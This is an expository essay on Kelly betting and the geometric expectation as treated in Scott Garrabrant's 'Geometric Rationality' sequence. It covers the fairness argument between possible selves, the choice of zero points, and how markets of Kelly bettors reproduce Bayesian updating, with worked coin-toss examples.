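# Kelly betting and the geometric expectation in Scott Garrabrant's Geometric Rationality

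## Kelly betting and the geometric expectation

Kelly betting is a rule for deciding how much money to stake on a favourable bet. The bettor stakes the share of their wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth after the bet. J. L. Kelly Jr. derived the rule at Bell Labs in 1956, and gamblers and investors have used it widely since. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the same definition and cautions in a footnote that the rule is not optimal for every investor, even in the long run.

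The rule is also the clearest example in Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of eight posts on the forum LessWrong dated from 21 November to 21 December 2022. Garrabrant, a mathematician, uses the title phrase for techniques that tend to maximize a geometric average, which multiplies the possible values together. Standard decision theory maximizes an arithmetic average, which adds them. He had wanted to write the sequence for months and had set aside December for it, but in November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement with many followers among LessWrong's readers. Garrabrant thought people would now be especially interested in the theory, so he brought the work forward in a week-long sprint.

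### Kelly's rule

Suppose a bettor has $100 in total and knows that a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who doesn't know this offers even odds, so each dollar bet on heads wins a dollar if the coin lands heads and is lost if it lands tails. How much should the bettor stake?

The usual starting point is the arithmetic expectation, written E, which is the sum of each possible value times its probability. With a stake of $20, the bettor ends with $120 or $80, so E = 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 80 = $104. Each further dollar bet on heads raises E by 20 cents, so betting the whole $100 gives the highest E, $120.

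Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked what happens to a gambler who bets that way repeatedly. His gambler has a private wire that brings the results of, say, evenly matched baseball games before the public hears them. Some results arrive garbled, so a bet on the reported winner succeeds with a probability somewhat above one half, like a bet on the biased coin. Staking everything each time maximizes expected capital, which with the 60 percent coin grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, to about $619 after ten rounds. But the gambler has only a 0.6 percent chance of holding $102,400 at that point and a 99.4 percent chance of having nothing, since a single tails loses everything. Kelly thought the high expectation "would be little comfort" to someone who was probably broke.

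He therefore had the gambler bet a fixed fraction f of current capital in each round. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, a starting capital V₀ has become

V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

whatever order the wins and losses came in. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and dividing by the number of rounds N gives the average logarithm of growth per round:

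(1/N) log(V/V₀) = (W/N) log(1 + f) + (L/N) log(1 − f)

Over many rounds the share of wins W/N approaches p, the probability of winning, and L/N approaches 1 − p. The growth rate therefore settles at

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is also the expected logarithm of the growth factor in one single round. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and solving for f gives

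f = 2p − 1

The curve of g bends downward everywhere, so it has no other peak. The stake at the peak is 20 percent of current wealth for the 60 percent coin, or $20 of the first $100, and zero for a fair coin.

At this stake the winning factor is 1.2, twice the probability of heads, and the losing factor is 0.8, twice the probability of tails. The bettor could have reached the same position by putting $60 on heads and $40 on tails, since $40 on each side cancels out. Kelly proved in general that if the bookmaker keeps no margin, the gambler can spread all his capital over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities and ignore the posted odds. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, express the result as a ratio. If the gambler places a share *a* of capital on the outcome that occurs, and the odds imply a probability *b* for that outcome, capital grows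 by the factor *a*/*b*. In this example the factor is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for heads and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for tails. Once the track takes a cut, cancelling bets cost money and the proportional rule no longer works as it stands, though maximizing the expected logarithm still does.

Kelly was explicit that the logarithm has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. It comes in because winnings compound, so the logarithms of successive growth factors add up, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. The rule no longer applies when winnings can't be reinvested. Kelly's example was a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week for betting. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest E every week, and will almost surely end up ahead of anyone who divides it differently. Economists, especially Paul Samuelson, later attacked the rule over how much the compounding argument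 proves for a gambler who can reinvest.

### The geometric expectation

The quantity that Kelly's gambler maximizes also has a description without logarithms. The geometric expectation, written G, is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability:

G[x] = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ = exp(E[ln x])

The two expressions are equal because the logarithm of the product is p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + …, which is the arithmetic expectation of ln x, and exponentiating it gives back the product. When all the values are equally likely, G is the ordinary geometric mean, which for two values is the square root of their product. A positive value with a small enough probability barely changes the result, because raising it to that power gives a number close to 1. The values must not be negative.

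For the $20 stake, G = 120^0.6 × 80^0.4, or about $102.03. Other stakes on the same coin compare as follows.

| Stake on heads | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $20 | $120 | $80 | $104 | $102.03 |
| $40 | $140 | $60 | $108 | $99.76 |
| $100 | $200 | $0 | $120 | $0 |

G never exceeds E, and the two are equal when the amount is certain. Harwood points out in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* that anyone who chooses a gamble over a sure sum because its G is higher would also choose it on E, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, staking $40 on this coin has a higher E than keeping the $100 but a slightly lower G. G favours keeping the $100 over any stake above about $39, while E still favours betting.

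The stake with the highest G is always the Kelly stake. The Kelly stake maximizes E[ln x], which equals ln G, and because the logarithm is strictly increasing, G and ln G rank the stakes in the same order. Only the values differ. For the $20 stake, G is $102.03 and ln G is 4.625.

Because zero to any positive power is zero, any chance of ending with nothing makes G zero, whatever the other prizes. That is why the all-in bet scores $0 in the table. G is therefore the same for a one-in-a-million chance of ruin as for a 40 percent chance. *Should we maximize the geometric expectation*, an essay of April 2024, suggests replacing the zero with a tiny positive amount and comparing the options as that amount shrinks. A bettor who does this picks the option with the lowest chance of ruin and looks at the remaining outcomes only to break ties. The essay calls this repair "a bit hacky". Using the expected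 logarithm instead doesn't avoid the problem, since ln 0 is undefined.

### Garrabrant's "suspicious pattern"

*The Geometric Expectation*, the third post of the sequence, begins by observing that people interested in decision theory keep finding themselves maximizing the expectation of a logarithm in problems that look unrelated. They do it in Kelly betting, in Nash bargaining (a method for settling on one option when several parties want different things), and when they score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

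Garrabrant argues that the expression looks odd only because people who are more comfortable with addition take the logarithm of what each method maximizes, which is a multiplicative average. Nobody would define ordinary multiplication as the exponential of a sum of logarithms, though the definition would be correct. The product is explicit in Nash bargaining, which is usually stated as maximizing the product of the parties' gains. With two equally weighted parties, the square root of that product is the geometric mean of their gains.

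Forecasting with a logarithmic score is closely related to Kelly betting. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability r that the 60 percent coin will land heads. The expected score is 0.6 ln r + 0.4 ln(1 − r), which is highest when the forecaster honestly announces r = 0.6. Now suppose a bettor divides $100 between heads and tails in the proportions r and 1 − r. The bettor's wealth after the toss is $200 × r or $200 × (1 − r), so its G is $200 times the G of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. At r = 0.6, these are $102.03 and 0.51. The forecaster and the bettor are therefore solving the same problem, which supports Garrabrant's remark that there is, to a certain extent, only one instance of the pattern.

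Garrabrant's second argument is about units. The G of a sum of money is itself a sum of money, because the exponents 0.6 and 0.4 add to 1. The expected logarithm of wealth is not. If the same wealth is measured in cents, the expected logarithm goes from 4.625 to 9.230, because the change of unit adds a constant instead of multiplying by a hundred. Garrabrant asks, "What even is a log dollar?" This is a fair question about how to present the rule, but not a difficulty for the rule itself. Kelly took the logarithm of V/V₀, the ratio of final to starting capital, which has no unit. Dividing by starting wealth shifts every option's score by the same amount, so the choice doesn't change.

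Garrabrant's description is simpler because G is easier to grasp than an expected logarithm, and it makes the similarities between related ideas easier to see. It does not follow that anyone ought to maximize G. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) treats the two forms as equivalent ways of modelling the same agent. Someone who maximizes the G of wealth maximizes the E of its logarithm, and someone who maximizes the E of wealth, and so stakes the whole $100, maximizes the G of e raised to the power of wealth. Both the Kelly bettor and the reckless one are therefore geometric maximizers, and they differ only in the quantity whose G they maximize. To specify that quantity, Garrabrant's definition relies heavily on an informal phrase, saying that geometric rationality maximizes the geometric expectation of "natural features"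 of the world or the self. Wealth is plausibly a natural feature, but its exponential is not.

*Should we maximize the geometric expectation* argues against treating the two descriptions as interchangeable. Alice and Bob may agree completely on how good each outcome is, while Alice ranks gambles by E and Bob ranks them by G. It would be strange to tell Bob that he secretly has a different view of the outcomes. This seems right when something other than choices among gambles fixes the scale of value, as a count of dollars does. G is then a real alternative to E, not just a change of notation. But Bob still has to give Alice a reason for averaging his way, and the neatness of the formula isn't one. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a reader's reconstruction of the sequence from December 2025, makes a similar point, saying that why anyone would want to maximize log-dollars remains confusing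 until one brings in bargaining.

### Total wealth, not the gain

A commenter on *The Geometric Expectation* raised a puzzle about a fair coin flip that pays $0.01 on one side and $100 on the other. The geometric expectation of the payment is √(0.01 × 100) = $1, which is absurdly low for an even chance of $100. But if the commenter starts with $1,000, the geometric expectation of total wealth after the flip is √(1,000.01 × 1,100) = $1,048.81. This values the flip at $48.81, a little under its arithmetic value of about $50. The puzzle is what rule makes the first calculation wrong.

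As another commenter replied, one maximizes the bank account, not the addition to it. Kelly's derivation already requires this, because the factors that compound multiply the whole capital. The $1 is what the flip is worth to someone who owns nothing.

Daniel Bernoulli gave the rule in a 1738 Latin paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He values a gamble by adding each possible gain to the gambler's existing fortune, taking the geometric average of the totals, and subtracting that fortune. In his example, a gambler who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair coin. The position is worth √(50 × 150), less than 87 ducats, so the gambler has in effect thrown away more than 13. A gambler with 200 ducats who makes the same bet loses only a little over 6. Unlike Kelly, Bernoulli justified the rule by assuming that the value of a small gain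 is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which yields the logarithm as a measure of the value of money.

Ranking options by E doesn't require knowing the bettor's total wealth, because adding a constant to every outcome of every option adds the same constant to every E. Adding a constant can change the ranking by G. In the table above, keeping the $100 ranks higher than staking $40, with a geometric expectation of $100 compared to $99.76. If the bettor also has $900 in a savings account, the geometric expectations become $1,000 and $1,007.23, so staking $40 ranks higher. Staking $40 has an E $8 higher than not betting in both cases.

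So a Kelly bettor has to know what counts as wealth, which is less obvious than the coin example suggests. Bernoulli included earning power. He observed that a beggar who takes in ten ducats a year would hardly accept fifty ducats to give up begging for good, so the beggar's wealth must be more than fifty ducats. By that standard, a salaried worker with $100 in the bank has much more than $100 and should stake more than $20 on the coin. Money at least has a natural candidate for zero, which is having none. Other quantities that people care about, including utility, may not have one. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, the last post of the sequence, Garrabrant lists "Where do the zero points come from?" among the flaws that his earlier posts had not drawn attention to.

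## The fairness argument for Kelly betting

Kelly's case for his rule depends on a long run of bets whose winnings compound. In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, the second post of the sequence, Garrabrant argues for the same stake for reasons he thinks hold even for someone who bets only once. He calls the compounding argument very good but sets it aside, and treats choosing a stake as a problem of fairness between people who might exist.

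### Possible selves

After the toss of a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads, the bettor will be either a person who sees heads or a person who sees tails. Garrabrant calls these two possible selves stakeholders in the decision. Betting the whole $100 on heads gives heads-self $200 and tails-self nothing. He grants that this bet is best for maximizing expected value, because heads-self is 1.5 times as likely to exist, so each dollar heads-self gets counts 1.5 times as much. But he suggests that tails-self might rightfully own 40 percent of the money, in which case a bettor who puts it all on heads is seizing tails-self's share for the greater good.

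If each self controls its own share, heads-self bets $60 on heads and tails-self bets $40 on tails. As in Kelly's proportional rule, the $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving the Kelly stake of $20 on heads.

This shortcut requires a bookmaker who offers both sides and keeps no margin. For other odds Garrabrant has the selves settle the stake by Nash bargaining. His argument then has four premises:

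1. Each possible self has a claim on the bettor's present wealth in proportion to its probability.
2. Each self values money linearly, so a second $100 is worth as much to it as the first.
3. If the selves don't agree, each gets nothing.
4. They choose the stake by Nash bargaining, with their probabilities as weights.

Write h for the bettor's wealth after heads and t for wealth after tails. Weighted Nash bargaining picks the stake that maximizes

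(h − z₁)^0.6 × (t − z₂)^0.4

where z₁ and z₂ are the zero points, the amounts that the two selves get without an agreement. Premise 2 allows the formula to use dollars in place of utilities, and premise 3 sets both zero points to $0. What remains is h^0.6 × t^0.4, the geometric expectation of wealth, and the stake that maximizes it is the Kelly stake. No step refers to a second bet.

People usually multiply gains instead of adding them because nobody knows how to compare one person's utility with another's. Doubling the scale of one party's utility doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. That reason doesn't apply here, because both selves count in dollars and are versions of the same bettor. Garrabrant thinks one might want to use Nash bargaining for the sake of fairness even where comparison is possible, so Premise 4 rests on fairness alone.

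### When the bookmaker takes a cut

Garrabrant's second example changes the odds so that a winning bet on either side pays only 95 cents per dollar. If the selves still bet $60 and $40 separately, the bettor ends with $117 after heads (100 + 57 − 40) or $78 after tails (100 + 38 − 60). This is wasteful because betting $40 on each side loses $2 whichever way the coin lands. Cancelling those bets and keeping only the remaining $20 on heads would leave the bettor with $119 or $80, which is better for both selves.

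The Kelly stake is slightly smaller than that. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) gives the general formula for a bet that wins b dollars per dollar staked with probability p:

f = (bp − (1 − p))/b

With b = 0.95 and p = 0.6, f is 0.1789, or $17.89 of the $100. The bettor ends with $117 after heads or about $82.11 after tails. Heads-self gets the same amount as it would have from betting separately, so the whole gain from betting together goes to tails-self.

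Each dollar the bettor doesn't stake on heads costs heads-self 95 cents and leaves tails-self a dollar better off, so every possible stake satisfies h + 0.95t = 195. The bargain with zero points of $0 splits the $195 in the ratio 60 to 40, giving $117 to heads-self and $78 to tails-self. Tails-self now pays only 95 cents for each dollar, so its $78 buys $82.11. The same thing happens whenever the bookmaker pays equally reduced odds on both sides and the bet on heads is still worth making.

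*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* derives the Kelly formula from a trade between the selves. The self with the smaller share agrees not to bet, and the other self reduces its bet by the amount the first would have won. The derivation assumes reciprocal odds, so if heads pays 95 cents per dollar, tails pays 1/0.95, or about $1.05. Tails-self would have won $42.11 by betting its $40, so heads-self cuts its bet from $60 to $17.89, which is the Kelly stake.

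But with reciprocal odds the bookmaker has no margin, so the selves have no gain to divide. They would also end with $117 and $82.11 if they bet separately. If both sides instead pay 95 cents per dollar, tails-self would win only $38 by betting separately. The same trade then produces a stake of $22, and heads-self takes the whole gain.

| Arrangement at 95 cents per dollar | Net stake on heads | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails |
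|---|---|---|---|
| Selves bet $60 and $40 separately | none (both bets stand) | $117.00 | $78.00 |
| Nash bargain, zero points $0 (Kelly) | $17.89 | $117.00 | $82.11 |
| Opposite bets cancelled | $20.00 | $119.00 | $80.00 |
| Nash bargain, zero points $117 and $78 | $20.36 | $119.34 | $79.64 |
| Trade from *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* | $22.00 | $120.90 | $78.00 |

### Where the zero points come from

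Every stake from $17.89 to $22 leaves both selves at least as well off as betting separately. The Kelly stake is at the low end of this range, which is an odd place for a fair division of the gain. It is there because premise 3 measures each self's gain relative to having no money. But Garrabrant introduces the bargain as a way to split what the selves gain by not betting on both sides. If they are dividing that gain, the natural zero points are the $117 and $78 they would have without the deal.

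Garrabrant doesn't calculate this case. With a stake of s dollars, heads-self gains 0.95s − 17 and tails-self gains 22 − s. The weighted product (0.95s − 17)^0.6 × (22 − s)^0.4 is highest at a stake of about $20.36, where heads-self gains $2.34 and tails-self gains $1.64. So the other three premises, with a zero point that seems at least as reasonable, don't lead to Kelly betting. There is no difference at even odds, because separate betting already yields the Kelly result of $120 or $80 and leaves nothing to bargain over.

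Reading "no agreement" more literally has a bigger effect, because a bettor who can't decide on a stake normally keeps the $100. If both zero points are $100, any stake on heads leaves tails-self below its zero point, so tails-self refuses. The bettor would then turn down every bet that could lose money, however good the odds.

Intermediate zero points give intermediate stakes. At even odds, if each self is guaranteed $50, the bargain is over the remaining $100 of the $200 total, and the stake is $10. In general, the bettor stakes 20 percent of the wealth above the zero point. Choosing a zero point is therefore the same problem as deciding what counts as wealth, which the bargaining argument doesn't solve.

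One defence of zero is the suggestion in *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* that nobody getting anything is a natural starting point for people who divide goods behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of them they will be. On this view, neither self owns any of the $100 until they agree. The defence is coherent but hard to reconcile with premise 1. If tails-self rightfully owns $40, it should still have $40 when the talks break down, and could bet it and end with $78. To keep the zero, Garrabrant would have to drop the language of ownership and treat the probabilities only as bargaining weights. Earlier in the sequence, he describes the zero point as an attempt to define an achievable default world, and leaves open how to find it. He admits at the end that he hasn't explained where zero points come from, and that gap affects his simplest example as well as the harder cases about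 utility.

### Claims of people who may never exist

Another objection to premise 1 is that only one of the selves will ever exist. When a policy enriches one neighbour by impoverishing another, both exist, and the poorer one can complain that the other has the money. After an all-in bet lands tails, only the poor self exists, and that person chose the bet knowing the odds, so it is hard to say who has wronged whom.

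Garrabrant replies by comparing the bettor who maximizes expected wealth to a society that gives all its resources to the one member who gets the most utility from them. Either policy would be fine if the winner could compensate the losers afterwards. But the bettor who wins when the coin lands heads can't send money to the world where it lands tails, so the high average doesn't help the bettor who goes broke there.

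This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a large expected value compensates a bettor in the outcomes where they are ruined. It doesn't establish that a possible person has a claim to a share. Someone can accept that the loss after tails is uncompensated and still think a 60 percent chance of $200 is worth a 40 percent chance of nothing. Talking about possible selves vividly describes the reluctance many people feel about such a bet, but it gives a bettor who doesn't feel that reluctance little reason to start feeling it.

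A related objection starts from premise 2. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor at every level of wealth, the bettor should stake everything, which has an expected result of $120. The Kelly stake has an expected result of $104, so fairness costs $16 in expectation. Garrabrant can reply that premise 2 describes how each self values money within its own outcome and leaves open how to weigh one outcome against another. But that reply makes it unclear what "linear" means. In standard decision theory, a utility function summarizes a person's choices among gambles, so someone whose utility is linear in money cares only about expected money when choosing among them.

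Garrabrant's version of the argument doesn't rule out gambles in which the bettor randomizes the stake. He treats the coin as uncertainty about who the bettor is and averages over it geometrically, but he averages arithmetically over any randomness in the bettor's own action. Suppose the bettor spins a wheel to stake the whole $100 with probability 20 percent and otherwise nothing. Heads-self's expected wealth is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = $120, and tails-self's is $80. A plain $20 stake gives the same figures, so the two plans rank equally in the bargain. But the wheel adds an 8 percent chance of losing everything, which makes the geometric expectation of final wealth zero, so a Kelly bettor would refuse it.

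Garrabrant points out that the bettor never needs a wheel, because changing the size of the stake has the same effect. This is enough to recover the Kelly stake, but recovering the Kelly bettor's whole ranking of gambles also requires giving separate claims to the selves who see different results on the wheel. It is not obvious why a coin should divide the bettor into stakeholders when a wheel doesn't.

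### What the argument adds to logarithmic utility

The mix of two averages also appears in the formal definition that Garrabrant gives in a later post of the sequence. He says that the definition isn't good enough and means it only for that post. A lottery here is a set of outcomes with probabilities. A preference ordering is geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution P over utility functions such that the agent prefers whichever lottery L has the higher

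G over U drawn from P of ( E over outcomes drawn from L of U )

The agent computes the arithmetic expectation of each utility function and then takes the geometric expectation of the results. An agent who is rational in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) maximizes the arithmetic expectation of a single utility function. This is the special case in which P puts all its weight on one function.

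Garrabrant illustrates the difference with a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. To apply the definition with made-up utilities, suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 0.1, 0.5 and 1 to Bob, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 to Alice. With equal weights, the geometric mean of their utilities is 0.20 for Atlanta and 0.32 for Boston, so they choose Boston if California isn't an option.

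An 80 percent chance of the California job makes the couple switch their fallback from Boston to Atlanta, because Bob already does well in most outcomes. With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob's expected utility is 0.82 and Alice's is 0.24, for a geometric mean of 0.44. With Boston, the figures are 0.90 and 0.20, for a mean of 0.42. The switch violates the VNM axiom of independence, which requires that mixing the same chance of a third option into two lotteries leave their ranking unchanged.

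A Kelly bettor never does anything like this. When a reader asked how Kelly betting fits the definition, Garrabrant replied that the definition is more centrally about Nash bargaining. He conceded that one can equally well describe a Kelly bettor as having logarithmic utility, which makes Kelly betting compatible with VNM rationality.

StrivingForLegibility proves that the equivalence between E and G extends to a whole family of averages. Each one applies a continuous, strictly increasing function f to the values, takes the arithmetic expectation, and then applies the inverse of f. With f(x) = x this is the arithmetic expectation, with f(x) = ln x the geometric, and with f(x) = −1/x the harmonic, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. Whichever average is chosen, an agent is VNM rational exactly when there is some quantity whose average represents the agent's preferences, so none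 of these averages, used alone, can describe a preference that the others can't.

The quantity may be strange. For example, a Kelly bettor whose wealth w always stays below $1,000 maximizes the harmonic expectation of 1/ln(1000/w), which is not a natural way to describe the bettor's aims. Nesting one geometric expectation inside another stays within the VNM framework, because the two collapse into a single geometric expectation over all the cases. As StrivingForLegibility notes, leaving the framework requires mixing different kinds of expectation, as in Garrabrant's geometric expectation of arithmetic expectations.

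So if each possible self's utility is linear in money, someone who bets out of fairness to those selves chooses the same stakes as someone with logarithmic utility. The fairness argument offers a reason for choosing them. If the bettor's utility is already logarithmic, fairness to possible selves leads to different stakes than maximizing expected utility does.

Garrabrant considers a bettor whose utility is ln(1 + wealth), with the extra dollar there to avoid the logarithm of zero. For the 60 percent coin at even odds, VNM rationality means maximizing

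0.6 ln(101 + s) + 0.4 ln(101 − s)

and the best stake is 20 percent of $101, or $20.20. In the fairness argument each self brings this utility to the bargain, with no money as the zero point. The bettor then maximizes the expected logarithm of a logarithm:

0.6 ln(ln(101 + s)) + 0.4 ln(ln(101 − s))

The best stake falls to about $16.67. One comment on *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* objects that taking the geometric expectation of utility makes no sense, because utility is by definition the function whose ordinary expectation a person's behaviour maximizes. If the bettor's utility in this sense is ln(1 + wealth), the bettor prefers to stake $20.20, and that figure already accounts for all of their dislike of risk. To defend $16.67, Garrabrant has to hold that fairness should override the bettor's preferences among gambles.

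The fairness stake also depends heavily on the extra dollar, which Garrabrant added to avoid an infinity. If the bettor adds one cent instead and again counts utility from having no money, the fairness stake rises from $16.67 to a little over $18, while the VNM stake moves only from $20.20 to $20.00. The fairness stake changes this much because the added constant determines how far the bettor's present utility is from the zero point.

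Garrabrant isn't sure he endorses going this far, though he thinks it "not entirely crazy". Betting this way would give up the neat fit between Kelly betting and Bayesian updating. He also doesn't know how to check whether his preferences are logarithmic in wealth, since he might only think so because Kelly intuitions are hard-coded into him. In that case, the bettor who stakes $16.67 has applied the same caution twice.

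## How Kelly bettors reproduce Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses after an observation. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. When several people with different beliefs all Kelly bet, money moves between them in the same way.

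### Three bettors and one coin

The bettor with $100 who gives heads a 60 percent chance is the narrator of Garrabrant's *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*. He has two friends, Kelly and Marge. Kelly also has $100 but gives heads only a 10 percent chance. Marge has $200 and knows little about coins, but she knows what the other two believe and thinks each is equally likely to be right, so her probability of heads is the average, 35 percent. All three can bet on either side at even odds.

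| Bettor | Probability of heads | Kelly stake | Wealth after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 |
| Kelly | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 |
| Narrator and Kelly together | 35% on average | $60 on tails, net | $140 |
| Marge | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 |

After the coin lands heads, the narrator has six times as much money as Kelly. Marge gave their views equal weight, and heads was six times as likely on the narrator's view as on Kelly's (0.6 against 0.1). By Bayes' rule she now gives the narrator's view a probability of 6/7 and Kelly's 1/7. Her new probability of heads is

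6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 = 37/70

or about 53 percent. Marge has changed sides, and on the next toss she stakes $8 of her $140 on heads. The narrator stakes $24 on heads and Kelly stakes $16 on tails, which also comes to $8 on heads. The pair has changed sides too, although neither of them has changed their mind. If the second toss lands tails, the narrator has $96 and Kelly has $36, a ratio of 8 to 3. Bayes' rule gives the same odds after one heads and one tails, since 0.6 × 0.4 is to 0.1 × 0.9 as 8 is to 3.

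A group of Kelly bettors bets like one person with their pooled wealth and the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. Garrabrant calls this property compositionality. People who stake everything on the side they think is more likely don't have this property. If they bet that way, the narrator would put $100 on heads and Kelly $100 on tails, which cancel out, while Marge would put $200 on tails. Garrabrant compares this to voting, where grouping people into blocs can change the result under majority rule but not under proportional representation.

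### Why wealth shares become probabilities

The general proof is short. Let m(x) be the price of a ticket that pays $1 if outcome x occurs and nothing otherwise. Suppose there is a ticket for every outcome, everyone can buy or sell at the same price, and the prices add up to $1. By Kelly's proportional rule, a bettor with wealth w and probabilities P(x) spends wP(x) on tickets for x and, if x occurs, ends with

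w′ = w × P(x)/m(x)

For two bettors who face the same prices, the ratio of their wealth after x is

w₁′/w₂′ = (w₁/w₂) × (P₁(x)/P₂(x))

The price cancels. What is left is Bayes' rule written as odds: the old ratio times the ratio of the probabilities that the two bettors gave to what happened. In a larger group, bettor i's share of the total wealth becomes

wᵢPᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(x)

which is the new probability of i's view if the old probabilities were the old wealth shares. The sum in the denominator also explains compositionality, because it is the amount the whole group spends on x, and a single bettor with the pooled wealth and averaged beliefs would spend the same.

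Kelly bettors can reproduce Bayesian updating even if they lose money as a group. The narrator and Kelly together lost $60 on the first toss. Garrabrant separates their bets into a net bet against the house and an internal bet over who controls the money they end up with. The internal bet follows Bayes' rule. If the two bet only with each other, their total stays at $200, so the price of a heads ticket must equal their average belief, 35 cents. After heads, the narrator has $171.43 and Kelly has $28.57, again a ratio of 6 to 1.

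The result depends on the conditions as well as the betting rule. The table below shows what the narrator and Kelly would have under other arrangements after the coin lands heads once.

| Arrangement | Narrator | Kelly | Narrator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly stakes at even odds | $120 | $20 | 85.7% (6/7) |
| Kelly stakes, winning bets pay 95 cents per dollar | $117 | $20.53 | 85.1% |
| Kelly stakes, no bets on tails allowed | $120 | $100 | 54.5% |
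| Half the Kelly stake at even odds | $110 | $60 | 64.7% |
| Everything on the likelier side | $200 | $0 | 100% |

A bookmaker's margin causes only a small error in the shares, but it also breaks compositionality. At 95 cents per dollar, the narrator and Kelly together stake a net $61.58 on tails, while Marge stakes $56.32, because the pair pays the bookmaker for bets that offset each other. They could avoid this by first betting with each other without a fee. A ban on betting on tails does more damage, because Kelly then can't risk any money on her view and loses nothing when it does badly.

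Staking everything causes the opposite error, an update that is too large. Kelly thought heads had a 10 percent chance, so one heads is evidence against her view but doesn't refute it. Yet she loses all her money, and no later run of tails can restore her influence. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis loses all its probability only if it gave the observation zero probability.

None of this gives an individual who follows Bayes' rule a reason to Kelly bet. Marge could revise her probability to 37/70 and then stake all $140 on heads to maximize her expected wealth, and her beliefs would still be Bayesian. The link is between Bayes' rule and how money moves within a group of Kelly bettors. It applies to a single person only if, as Garrabrant suggests, we think of that person as a collection of hypotheses betting with each other.

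### Markets of Kelly bettors

The result was known well before Garrabrant's sequence. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock proved that the price in a market of Kelly bettors is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, and that wealth moves between them by Bayes' rule. They describe one of their derivations of the price as a simplification of Rubinstein's work from the 1970s. When the bettors have equal wealth, the price is the average of their beliefs, a case that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) uses. *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets* (2012) derives the formula wP(x)/m(x) for many outcomes and identifies the process with Bayesian learning.

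Wealth may be a poor prior, since rich people aren't more likely to be right about a coin, but Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this does limited harm to the market's forecasts. They use log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed and added up over the rounds, so lower is better. Over any sequence of outcomes, the market price's total loss exceeds that of any one bettor by at most ln(1/s), where s is that bettor's starting share of the wealth. This is because a bettor's share grows by a factor of e for each unit by which the market's loss exceeds the bettor's, and no share can exceed 1. If the best forecaster starts with only 1 percent of the money, the market's total loss exceeds that forecaster's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however many rounds they play. The market can still forecast badly if every bettor does.

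In a simulation, the same researchers gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and random fixed beliefs about an event whose true probability was 50 percent. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, the distribution of wealth across beliefs almost exactly matched the posterior distribution of a Bayesian who had initially considered every possible frequency equally likely. This happened because money moved to the bettors whose beliefs fitted the results, even though no individual bettor updated.

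*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses the same mechanism to compare forecasts that change during a game. In its example, Bob and Alice start with $50 each and bet against each other as they revise their estimates of the home team's chance of winning. At the start of the four quarters, Bob's estimates are 80, 50, 50 and 80 percent, and Alice's are 50, 50, 80 and 80 percent. The home team wins. The usual methods give both forecasters the same average score, but Bob ends with $40.55 and Alice with $59.45, because Bob twice changed his estimate to the one Alice already held.

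Beuoy also simulated a volleyball-like game and compared a correct model of it with an incorrect one in 110 pairings. After one game, comparing bankrolls identified the correct model more reliably than comparing average scores in 50 pairings and less reliably in 46. When the bankrolls carried over for five games, they were more reliable in 98 pairings and less reliable in 11. These results are good evidence that the method is useful, but the comparison with Bayes' rule is loose. Bob's holdings fall to about $45 after the first quarter because the forecasts have changed, before anyone knows who will win. Beuoy can call that Bayesian only by treating the market's current probabilities as the right ones for valuing unsettled bets.

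### Half Kelly as deference to the market

Many bettors stake only half the Kelly amount, often to limit their losses. Garrabrant gives a different reason. Suppose the narrator gives heads 60 percent, the market gives it 50 percent, and he thinks either could be right. He divides his $100 equally between the two views. He bets $10 of the first half on heads, following his own view, and none of the second half, because no bet looks favourable at the market's own probability. His total stake of $10 is half the Kelly stake for someone who gives heads 60 percent, and the full Kelly stake for someone who gives it 55 percent.

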